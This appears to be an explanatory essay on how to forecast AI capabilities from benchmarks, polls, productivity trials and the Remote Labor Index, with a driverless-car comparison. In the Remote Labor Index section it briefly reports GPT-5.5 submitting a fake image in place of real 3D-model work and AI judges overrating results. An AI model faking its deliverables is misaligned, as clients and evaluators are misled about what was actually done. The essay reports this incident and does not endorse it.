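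The January forecasts included ten predictions that do not depend on METR's tasks. They covered video games, event planning, film-making, game design and mathematics, with one easier milestone in each (an 80% chance of happening in 2026) and one harder one (20%). Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored them in mid-August:

| Area | Easier milestone | Harder milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Met | Not met |
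| Event planning | Unclear | Not met |
| Film-making | Close | Not met |
| Game design | Probably met | Not met |
| Mathematics | Met | Arguably met |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% sooner than predicted, but the evidence is suggestive at most. The stated chances imply that about five of the ten should happen by the end of December. By mid-August, two clearly had and two more arguably had. Mathematics was far ahead, with several systems earning perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, while no AI had yet organised a wedding. Cotra noted that the milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Cotra also left most of the scoring to two AI models.

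### Does success half the time mean much?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that METR's headline number, which is based on a 50% success rate, doesn't measure high reliability. In a two-candidate election, 50% of the vote separates winning from losing, but a company that wants to hand over its accounts to an AI agent has no reason to care about a 50% success rate and may need the agent to succeed 99 times in 100.

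METR answers that it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. One broken task could change the result. METR does publish an 80% horizon, which follows a very similar trend to the 50% horizon, and it expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend.

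The formula supports METR's point that measurement is difficult. Extending Opus 4.6's curve to a 99% success rate gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, but that number is close to meaningless because it comes mostly from a few failures on easy tasks. Counting those failures as successes nearly doubled even the 80% horizon, to more than two hours. METR's alternative curves also tended to raise the 80% horizon while lowering the 50% one, so a forecaster who discounts both is probably making one of them less accurate.

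But Marcus's objection is about the level, so a similar trend doesn't remove it. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon. If both double every 131 days, models will reach 80% reliability on 12-hour tasks more than a year after they reach 50%. The delay for 99% would be longer, but nobody yet knows by how much.

The gap may be even larger in real work. Naam estimates from a combined benchmark index that the best AI in September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the horizon for work inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, while much company work has neither.

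## Averaging many benchmarks, and the errors they share

METR's estimates for the newest models depend on a few dozen long tasks. A forecaster who wants more evidence can combine many benchmarks, as election forecasters combine polls. This reduces errors that differ from one benchmark to the next, but not any error they share.

Polls share much of their error. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. They used only polls from the last three weeks of each campaign, when few voters were still changing their minds. The typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what the pollsters' published margins implied. Polls of the same election also tended to miss on the same side, by about two points on average. Pollsters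 struggle to reach the same groups of people, and they use similar rules to guess who will vote.

If errors follow the usual bell-shaped curve, these figures imply a typical shared error of about 2.5 points and a further error of about 2.4 points specific to each poll. An average of N polls then has a typical error of

√(2.5² + 2.4²/N)

The error is 3.5 points for one poll, 2.6 for an average of ten and 2.5 for an average of a hundred. Averaging ten polls therefore removes about a quarter of the error, and adding another 90 removes almost none of the rest. In 2020, for example, the final national polls from 14 firms gave Joe Biden an average lead of 7.6 points, which Panagopoulos (2021) calculates was 3.1 points too high.

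Across all 608 elections the errors centred near zero, so forecasters can't correct the next polling average by a standard amount. They can only widen the range around it. Shared errors may be a growing problem. In the comments on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on the blog where Gelman writes, researchers who studied 6,375 polls of Senate elections report that errors have become smaller but more uniform. Averaging does less to reduce uniform errors.

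### How the capabilities index combines benchmarks

Benchmark percentages need a common scale before anyone can pool them, because 40% on a hard test may show more ability than 80% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, supplied the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

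score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point.

Models that take more than one test let us place the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and a model scores 88% on one and 12% on the other. Its capability is then two units above the easier test's difficulty and two units below the harder one's, so the tests are four units apart. A second model takes only the harder test and scores 50%. That puts it two units above the first model, and we can predict a score of about 98% on the easier test.

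Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but they overlap enough to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

A benchmark's slope affects how to read an early score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles). Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI, so the same gain in percentage points represents much less progress on ARC-AGI.

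According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Pooling the benchmarks makes the index's estimates precise. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.0, with a 90% interval from 153.3 to 156.6. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that interval covers less than three months of progress, whereas METR's 95% interval for the same model covers about 16 months.

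But the index's interval reflects only some of the possible errors. Epoch AI's formula gives each benchmark its own noise level, and has no term for an error that raises or lowers a model's scores on every benchmark. If a company's testing methods inflate its model's scores on all of them, the formula treats the increase as capability.

Agreement between benchmarks can't rule out shared errors. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But newer models do better on almost everything, so any two tests that cover several years of models will rank them similarly. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between its own measure of capability and Epoch AI's, but adds that almost any competent measure would pass this check.

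### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models has grown by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A gap of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To test how well the trend forecasts, they took it as it stood at the start of September 2024 and extended it over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low.

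In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Progress then sped up. Ho and colleagues chose that month for their test because it was close to the worst one for a straight-line forecast, so the test provides little evidence of how such forecasts do in ordinary years.

Epoch AI's data from September 2026 show how a forecaster who discounted the first reasoning models would have done. The table compares four of those models with the trend for non-reasoning models, which rises by about six points a year. The trend figures in the last two rows are extrapolated, because Epoch AI's data for this trend end in February 2025.

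| Model | Release | Index | Non-reasoning trend | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 4.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 11.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 18.8 |

The interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so some of its four-point lead over the trend could have been noise. The gap doubled within three months and kept growing, although halving the lead would have seemed prudent at the time. Epoch AI calculated these scores later, with more test results than anyone had in 2024. On these figures, the old trend was about ten months of progress behind by August 2025. Ho and colleagues used different data, and the size of the error depends on which models the trend is fitted to.

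Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same change of pace in four measures: the index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score and a score based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted several curves to the early data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated the test. On every measure except WeirdML, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best, and the reasoning line was two to three times as steep.

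The agreement among the three measures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models directly on the tasks. If AI improved more slowly at other work, all three overstate the general pace. WeirdML showed no acceleration, which may be because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

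### How many independent sources?

Costa's audit of the public record shows how concentrated the evidence behind a forecast can be. It contains 71 quantitative findings, most of them benchmark results. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of these, or 73.2%. Costa turns the concentration into an effective number of sources:

effective sources = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Each s is one source's share of the findings. Four sources with equal shares count as four. The audit has 16 sources, but METR's share is so large that together they count as only 1.85. If METR has mislabelled the length of its tasks, the mistake affects all 52 of its findings.

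Changing the test can also distort a trend. Costa compared the horizons of seven systems on METR's suite 1.0 and its successor, suite 1.1. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A system with twice another's horizon on the old suite would therefore have about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. A forecaster who used old-suite results for early models and new-suite results for later ones could mistake this stretching for faster progress. The estimate is rough because it rests on only seven systems, and Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure would take about 31.

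Forecasts that start from computing power have a different gap in their data. Only seven systems have both a compute estimate and a time horizon, because the two kinds of data mostly cover different systems. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have no public compute estimate, including every one from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but none has a time horizon from METR. More data of either kind would not help unless the same systems also had the other kind.

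These percentages describe Costa's collection and may not hold for AI evaluation as a whole. Costa, the only author, selected the systems partly to study how computing power relates to capability, which favoured sources such as METR. The audit also lists four known systems that it left out. The Epoch index gives a forecaster many more benchmarks, but those benchmarks may still share errors.

### Errors that push scores up or down

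Election forecasters know roughly how large the shared error in polls tends to be, but not which party it will favour next time. With AI scores, forecasters often know the direction of an error but not its size.

Scores come out too low when testers use weak prompts, leave out useful tools or allow too little computing. Researchers call this under-elicitation. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured the effect of computing limits by giving six models much larger token budgets than usual. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

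| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

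The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any of a model's many answers was right, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was correct. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. The results still rule out one standard correction for all benchmarks.

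On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the later ones. Scores measured at a fixed budget may therefore fall further below what models can do with each new generation, which would also make the measured growth rate too low.

Contamination, the leak of test questions into a model's training data, raises scores. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a direct check on four base models, models that have not yet had their final rounds of training. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question. Some models then reproduced other questions from the same test word for word, with the answers.

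When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, the average score of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first place to last. The other three models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. These drops measure the inflation only roughly, because ERNIE might have solved some of the leaked questions without relying on memory, and the check misses any leaked question that a model didn't recite.

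Contamination that affects all models equally is harder to notice because it doesn't change the rankings. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) ranked 47 older public models on original test questions and again on reworded versions. A model that has memorised the original wording should do worse on the new one. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect serious contamination, since a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on leaked mathematics questions fell 17 places.

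Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination among the public models was largely uniform, though their result would also fit models that had memorised very little. Equally inflated scores do not affect forecasts of which model will lead, but they make forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability too early.

Selective reporting also pushes scores up. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let some companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site also showed large gains, even when the versions were identical or nearly so. If ten scores differ only by chance, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above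 the truth.

Pooling doesn't remove this kind of error if a company picks the best version of its model for each benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the company's Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. An index built from such scores would not measure any single model that people can use.

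### Correcting the score before damping it

A forecaster who knows roughly how far an error has moved a score should move it back before damping for noise:

estimate = prior + (1 − damping factor) × (score − known error − prior)

The known error is positive when the score is too high and negative when it is too low. Suppose a system scores 60%, the prior for its true ability is 50%, and the damping factor is one half.

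| Known problem | Damping alone | Correction, then damping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 55% |
| A small budget cost the system 12 points | 55% | 61% |
| Leaked questions added 17 points | 55% | 46.5% |

No damping factor could produce the last two estimates, because damping always gives a number between the prior and the score. The best estimate is higher than the score with the small budget and lower than the prior with the leak.

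If the prior comes from earlier scores that had the same fault, the forecaster has to correct those too. But if the goal is to predict the score testers will publish in December under unchanged rules, the forecaster should leave the error in, because the published score will also contain it.

Usually the size of the error is itself uncertain. For N benchmarks with independent noise, the share of the corrected gap to keep is

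V / (V + v/N + u)

As in the polling model, V is the forecaster's uncertainty before the reading and v is the noise in one reading. The new term, u, is the remaining uncertainty about the shared error. If V is 16 and both v and u are 4, the damping factor is 0.33 with one benchmark and 0.22 with ten. It never falls below 0.2, however many benchmarks the forecaster adds. To reduce it further, the forecaster needs evidence that doesn't share the error, such as newly written questions, tests by an independent group or results from real work.

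## Early results from programmers and paid projects

Results from real work avoid some of the errors that benchmarks share, but they take months to collect, and AI systems change in the meantime. For example, a trial that METR ran in early 2025 found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Within a year, METR thought this was probably no longer true.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

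The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on that task. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

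The trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Outside experts predicted larger reductions, 39% among those in economics and 38% among those in machine learning. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had shortened the tasks by 20%.

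The raw difference was even larger, at 34%, but the coin tosses had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own time predictions. Those predictions separated long tasks from short ones reasonably well, even though the developers misjudged how AI would affect their speed.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They lost more time on tasks they knew well, where the AI lacked knowledge they carried in their heads. An earlier experiment had found that AI cut programmers' time by 56%, but their task was to write a very basic web server, which is much easier for AI than changing a large old program. Becker and colleagues warned against applying their result to small new projects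 or unfamiliar code, and warned that better models might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

### METR repeats the experiment

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February with a warning that they were unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Interval |
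|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saves time, but neither rules out a small slowdown. The larger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided any task that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin toss assigned to be done without AI.

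The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true saving, but does not know how large the error is. For example, if developers held back three of every ten equally long tasks, and AI would have halved the time on those, a measured saving of 4% on the rest would correspond to a true saving of about 18%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Timing tasks had become harder too, because developers often started on something else while they waited for an AI agent.

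A pollster can ask voters the same question in June and July, but when METR tried to repeat its measurement, better tools had changed who would take part. METR has since described several other designs, each with a drawback. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from picking tasks, but it would deter even more developers and give less precise results. Setting fixed tasks would also prevent picking, but it would lose the realism that made the first trial valuable.

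TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. The largest estimated speedup for any one developer was 25%, which is probably too high because it is the highest of 57 noisy estimates.

Later figures are much larger but come from weaker evidence. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The earlier date falls within the months when METR's trial measured a slowdown. METR surveyed different people and asked about value as well as speed, so the results don't contradict each other, but the trial is a good reason to distrust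 this kind of estimate. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, but others at METR dispute that conclusion. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. In METR's first trial, developers produced 47% more lines per hour of predicted work when they could use AI, even though they took longer.

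Epoch AI measures output in hours of work rather than lines of code. It asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. However, these are only the most productive days, and the hours are AI estimates. Together, these sources make a substantial speedup in 2026 likely but don't establish its size.

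### A noisy reading or an outdated one?

METR's first result was somewhat noisy, but a larger sample would not have kept it from going out of date. Damping for noise would have changed it only a little. Suppose a forecaster had expected a 38% saving, as the machine-learning experts did, and thought this could easily be off by 20 points. The trial's interval implies a typical error of about nine points. Weighting the forecast and the result by inverse variance gives a damping factor of roughly 0.2, and the forecaster would still conclude that AI slowed the work, making tasks take about 9% longer.

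Noise also probably doesn't explain the change among the developers who came back. If both intervals are 95% intervals and their errors are independent, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 40. The comparison is imperfect because the later figure leaves out six of the original 16 developers, but the known selection problem probably hid part of the improvement.

A heavier discount would have looked better in hindsight. The midpoint between the trial's result and the experts' forecast is a saving of about 10%, which falls between METR's two later estimates. But if the trial was right about early 2025, that figure was wrong by nearly 30 percentage points when the forecaster calculated it. Taking the midpoint would also give 10% for late 2025, 2026 and 2027, because the calculation doesn't account for how fast the tools improve.

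The forecaster should have treated the 19% slowdown as a measurement of how early-2025 tools affected experts working on familiar code, and then estimated separately how that effect would change. METR's estimate of the best models' time horizon rose from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025. Nobody knows how to convert that increase into minutes saved by a programmer, so it could not have supported a precise forecast, but it was a strong reason not to expect the slowdown to last.

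Programmers' opinions shifted just as fast. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and was calling them a powerful alien tool two months later. Wiblin attributes the wider change of mood mainly to Opus 4.5. That model came out months after METR had begun its second experiment, so the newer estimates were going out of date as well.

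### Paid projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) went out of date even faster. It tests whether AI can complete whole projects of the kind people buy from freelancers online. Its 240 projects include animations, architectural plans, audio editing and data analysis, and most came from freelancers who agreed to sell copies of past work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

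An AI agent gets the same brief and files that the freelancer had. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every attempt fails. Evaluators who rejected everything without looking would have agreed even more often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and the decisions get harder.

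In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Many failures were crude. For example, agents submitted corrupted files, or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
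| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The record therefore depends on one model that is far ahead of the others.

Better models account for only part of the rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July results also came from stronger software around the models, including a second AI agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for changes. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, adds that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50. Fable 5 completed only 218 of the 240 projects before US export controls interrupted the test. Counting the missing 22 as failures lowers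 its rate to 14.6%, still well above second place.

The human judges are expensive, but in the same report, AI judges rated GPT-5.5's work almost three times too highly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of its 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model itself. Even successful systems had obvious limits in July. The technology site The Decoder notes that none of the three Fable 5 examples in the announcement would have passed as finished work.

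As with METR's trial, noise was not the main reason the first result failed as a forecast. With 240 projects, a score of 2.5% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 5%. Even a forecast at the top of that range would have been more than 35 points too low for November 2026.

Mazeika and colleagues also used a second measure that worked better for scores this close to zero. They showed evaluators two AI attempts at the same project and asked which came closer to satisfying the client. Newer models generally did better on this comparison even though nearly all their work failed, so there was already evidence of progress despite the 2.5% score.

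The record score on FrontierMath had climbed from 2% to 40.7% in 13 months, and the index followed almost the same path. A forecaster who expected a similar climb would have been very accurate, but would have had no strong reason to base a forecast about freelance work on a mathematics test.

### Do benchmarks stand in for usefulness?

People can agree about how fast scores will rise and still disagree by decades about when AI will replace workers. Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey identifies this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who helped run the survey, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize.

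Erdil (2025) argues in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that forecasters who expect full automation within a few years are extending a trend in how impressive AI seems. No benchmark at the time measured the ability to automate remote work, and nobody knew how impressive a system had to be before it could do most remote jobs. Real workplaces are also messy in ways that tests leave out.

Erdil prefers to extrapolate revenue, which reflects what customers will pay for. He estimates that remote workers earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that amount in seven or eight years. Fast-growing industries usually slow down, as internet companies did after 2000, so his median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years.

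Lifland also thinks benchmarks leave a lot out, but that forecasters can estimate how much. They first predict when AI will reach the top of a relevant test, such as RE-Bench, and then list the gaps between that test and the real job. Real projects take longer, involve much more code and give slower feedback, and AI must also become cheap and fast enough to use. Forecasters estimate how long each gap will take to close and add the times together.

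Critics object that companies improve what they can measure. If benchmarks omit some skills because they are hard to measure, those skills will probably improve more slowly than benchmark scores, and a forecaster who assumes the same pace will predict too early a date. Lifland answers that harder benchmarks gradually let forecasters track these gaps.

METR's first trial supports Erdil's side. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete hour-long test tasks about half the time, yet experts worked more slowly with access to it. In a preliminary check, Becker and colleagues found that agents using the model could often write the core code for a task but left out documentation and tests that the projects required. A benchmark that checked only whether the program worked would have passed much of that code.

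Results on the Remote Labor Index have since strengthened Lifland's case. The index was designed to measure what Erdil said no benchmark captured, and its best score rose by almost 39 points within 13 months. AI companies' revenue also grew faster than forecasters expected. These results make it hard to argue that gains on tests don't carry over to paid work, though Erdil's forecast was about automating all remote work, which is a much higher bar.

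The index still leaves out much of that work. It excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and some that are hard to check, such as the hidden parts of websites. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that its projects are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can take over a profession.

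Even two tests of office work can show different gaps between the same models. Fable 5.2's automation rate is nearly twice that of Opus 5.5, but the two models score close together on AA-Briefcase, another office-work test in Anthropic's table, and Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead on one of that test's two scores. The automation rate also doesn't measure what happens to freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that demand is shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours.

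More accurate forecasts of benchmark scores will not settle the argument. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later, according to Epoch AI. In July 2026 Wiblin still counted the gap between tidy and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI.

**Election forecasters have less of this problem because a poll asks about the vote itself.** Voters may change their minds after June, but in November they make the choice the pollster asked about. A benchmark score measures performance on the benchmark, not on the job, even if the test is run the day before a company hands that job to AI. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use.

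As with Campbell's growth rate, forecasters can work out how a system's score converts to results in real use only from cases where they know both. METR's trials provide two such cases, one of them distorted by who took part. Forecasters could fit a line to two cases, but they would need more to test it.

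## Driverless cars, where early signs misled the optimists

In the AI cases so far, discounting early results has mostly made forecasts worse. Driverless cars are the clearest exception. They performed impressively in tests in the 2000s, and company leaders promised a public service within a few years, but the promised dates went by without one.

The tests began with races organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In March 2004 it set driverless vehicles a 150-mile course in the Mojave Desert, and the best travelled 7.3 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and all but one of the 23 finalists beat the previous year's best distance.

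DARPA moved its driverless-car race to streets with traffic in 2007. Six of 11 finalists completed the 60-mile course, which Government Technology described as far more than anyone had expected. The winner, Carnegie Mellon University's car Boss, took just over four hours, according to DARPA. The team's leader, Red Whittaker, said of public beliefs that "once the perception of what's possible changes, it never goes back", as quoted in Electronic Design's *Boss Collects $2 Million Paycheck In DARPA Urban Challenge*.

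Google hired engineers from the leading teams and began testing on public roads in 2009. In a 2012 video, a man who had lost most of his sight rode in one of its cars to a restaurant and a dry cleaner's, along a route engineers had prepared.

California also required companies to report how often a human safety driver took over from the car. In the first report, which covered the period up to November 2015, Google's cars drove about 1,200 miles per takeover. That rose to about 5,000 miles in 2016 and about 11,000 in 2018, by which time the project had become a separate company, Waymo.

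### Four forecasts and their outcomes

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will experience driverless cars within five years | Waymo took volunteers in 2017 with a safety driver on board, and opened rides without one to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Mark Fields, Ford, August 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals will work in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford never launched it, and Argo AI, which was developing the driving system, closed in 2022 |
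| Dan Ammann, General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis will be ready for big cities, at large scale, in 2019 | GM's subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, at night in part of San Francisco, and GM stopped funding the service in December 2024 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

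Discounting would have improved some of these dates. A forecaster who doubled each promised wait would have expected Google's service in September 2022, about two years too late instead of three years too early. Doubling GM's wait gives the start of 2022, about half a year before Cruise's first paid driverless rides, though those were on a far smaller scale than GM had promised. Doubling would still have left Tesla's date far too early, and no multiple would have made Ford's forecast correct.

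These predictions are famous failures made by people who had investors to impress, so they make the industry look more wrong than it was. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, who then ran Google's project, said the wait might be three years or thirty. He expected the cars to come first to places with good weather and easy roads, which is roughly what happened.

### Why the early signs misled people

The races and demonstrations tested the cars in easy conditions. The 2007 course was closed to the public and ran through a deserted neighbourhood on a former air force base, according to SPIE's *DARPA challenge video*. Professional drivers provided traffic, but there were no pedestrians or traffic lights. Even so, five of the 11 finalists failed to complete 60 miles.

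The takeover reports covered driving on real streets, but each company decided which takeovers counted and where to test, so it could improve its figure by moving to quieter roads. The Chinese company Baidu reported a takeover about every 200 miles in 2018 and every 18,000 miles in 2019. That put it ahead of Waymo, although it had driven less than a tenth as far that year. The reports didn't show how much of Baidu's improvement came from better driving.

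Even perfectly honest and comparable counts would have been far from the target. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, gives figures for American roads in 2013 that work out at one reported crash per 526,000 miles and one death per 92 million miles.

Google's distance per takeover roughly doubled each year between the first report and 2018. At that pace it would have reached 526,000 miles in about 2024 and 92 million in about 2031. This calculation treats every takeover as a crash that the safety driver prevented, which makes the dates too late. It also assumes steady progress, whereas Waymo's figure rose by only about a fifth in 2019. The calculation is crude, but a forecaster who fully accepted the trend and extended it to the level of safety the service needed would have doubted that driverless taxis would fill big cities in 2019.

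### How many miles show that a car is safe enough?

Traffic deaths are so rare that a test fleet can hardly measure their rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. The test has to be long enough that cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

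(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do that. If one person died during the test, the cars would need about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, by which time about 96 people would have died.

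By 2015 Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Even if they had been ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would have had an 87% chance of causing no deaths over that distance. The absence of deaths was therefore almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes, and forecasters should have stayed very close to their prior estimate. Automotive Fleet quotes Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

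### Waymo in 2026

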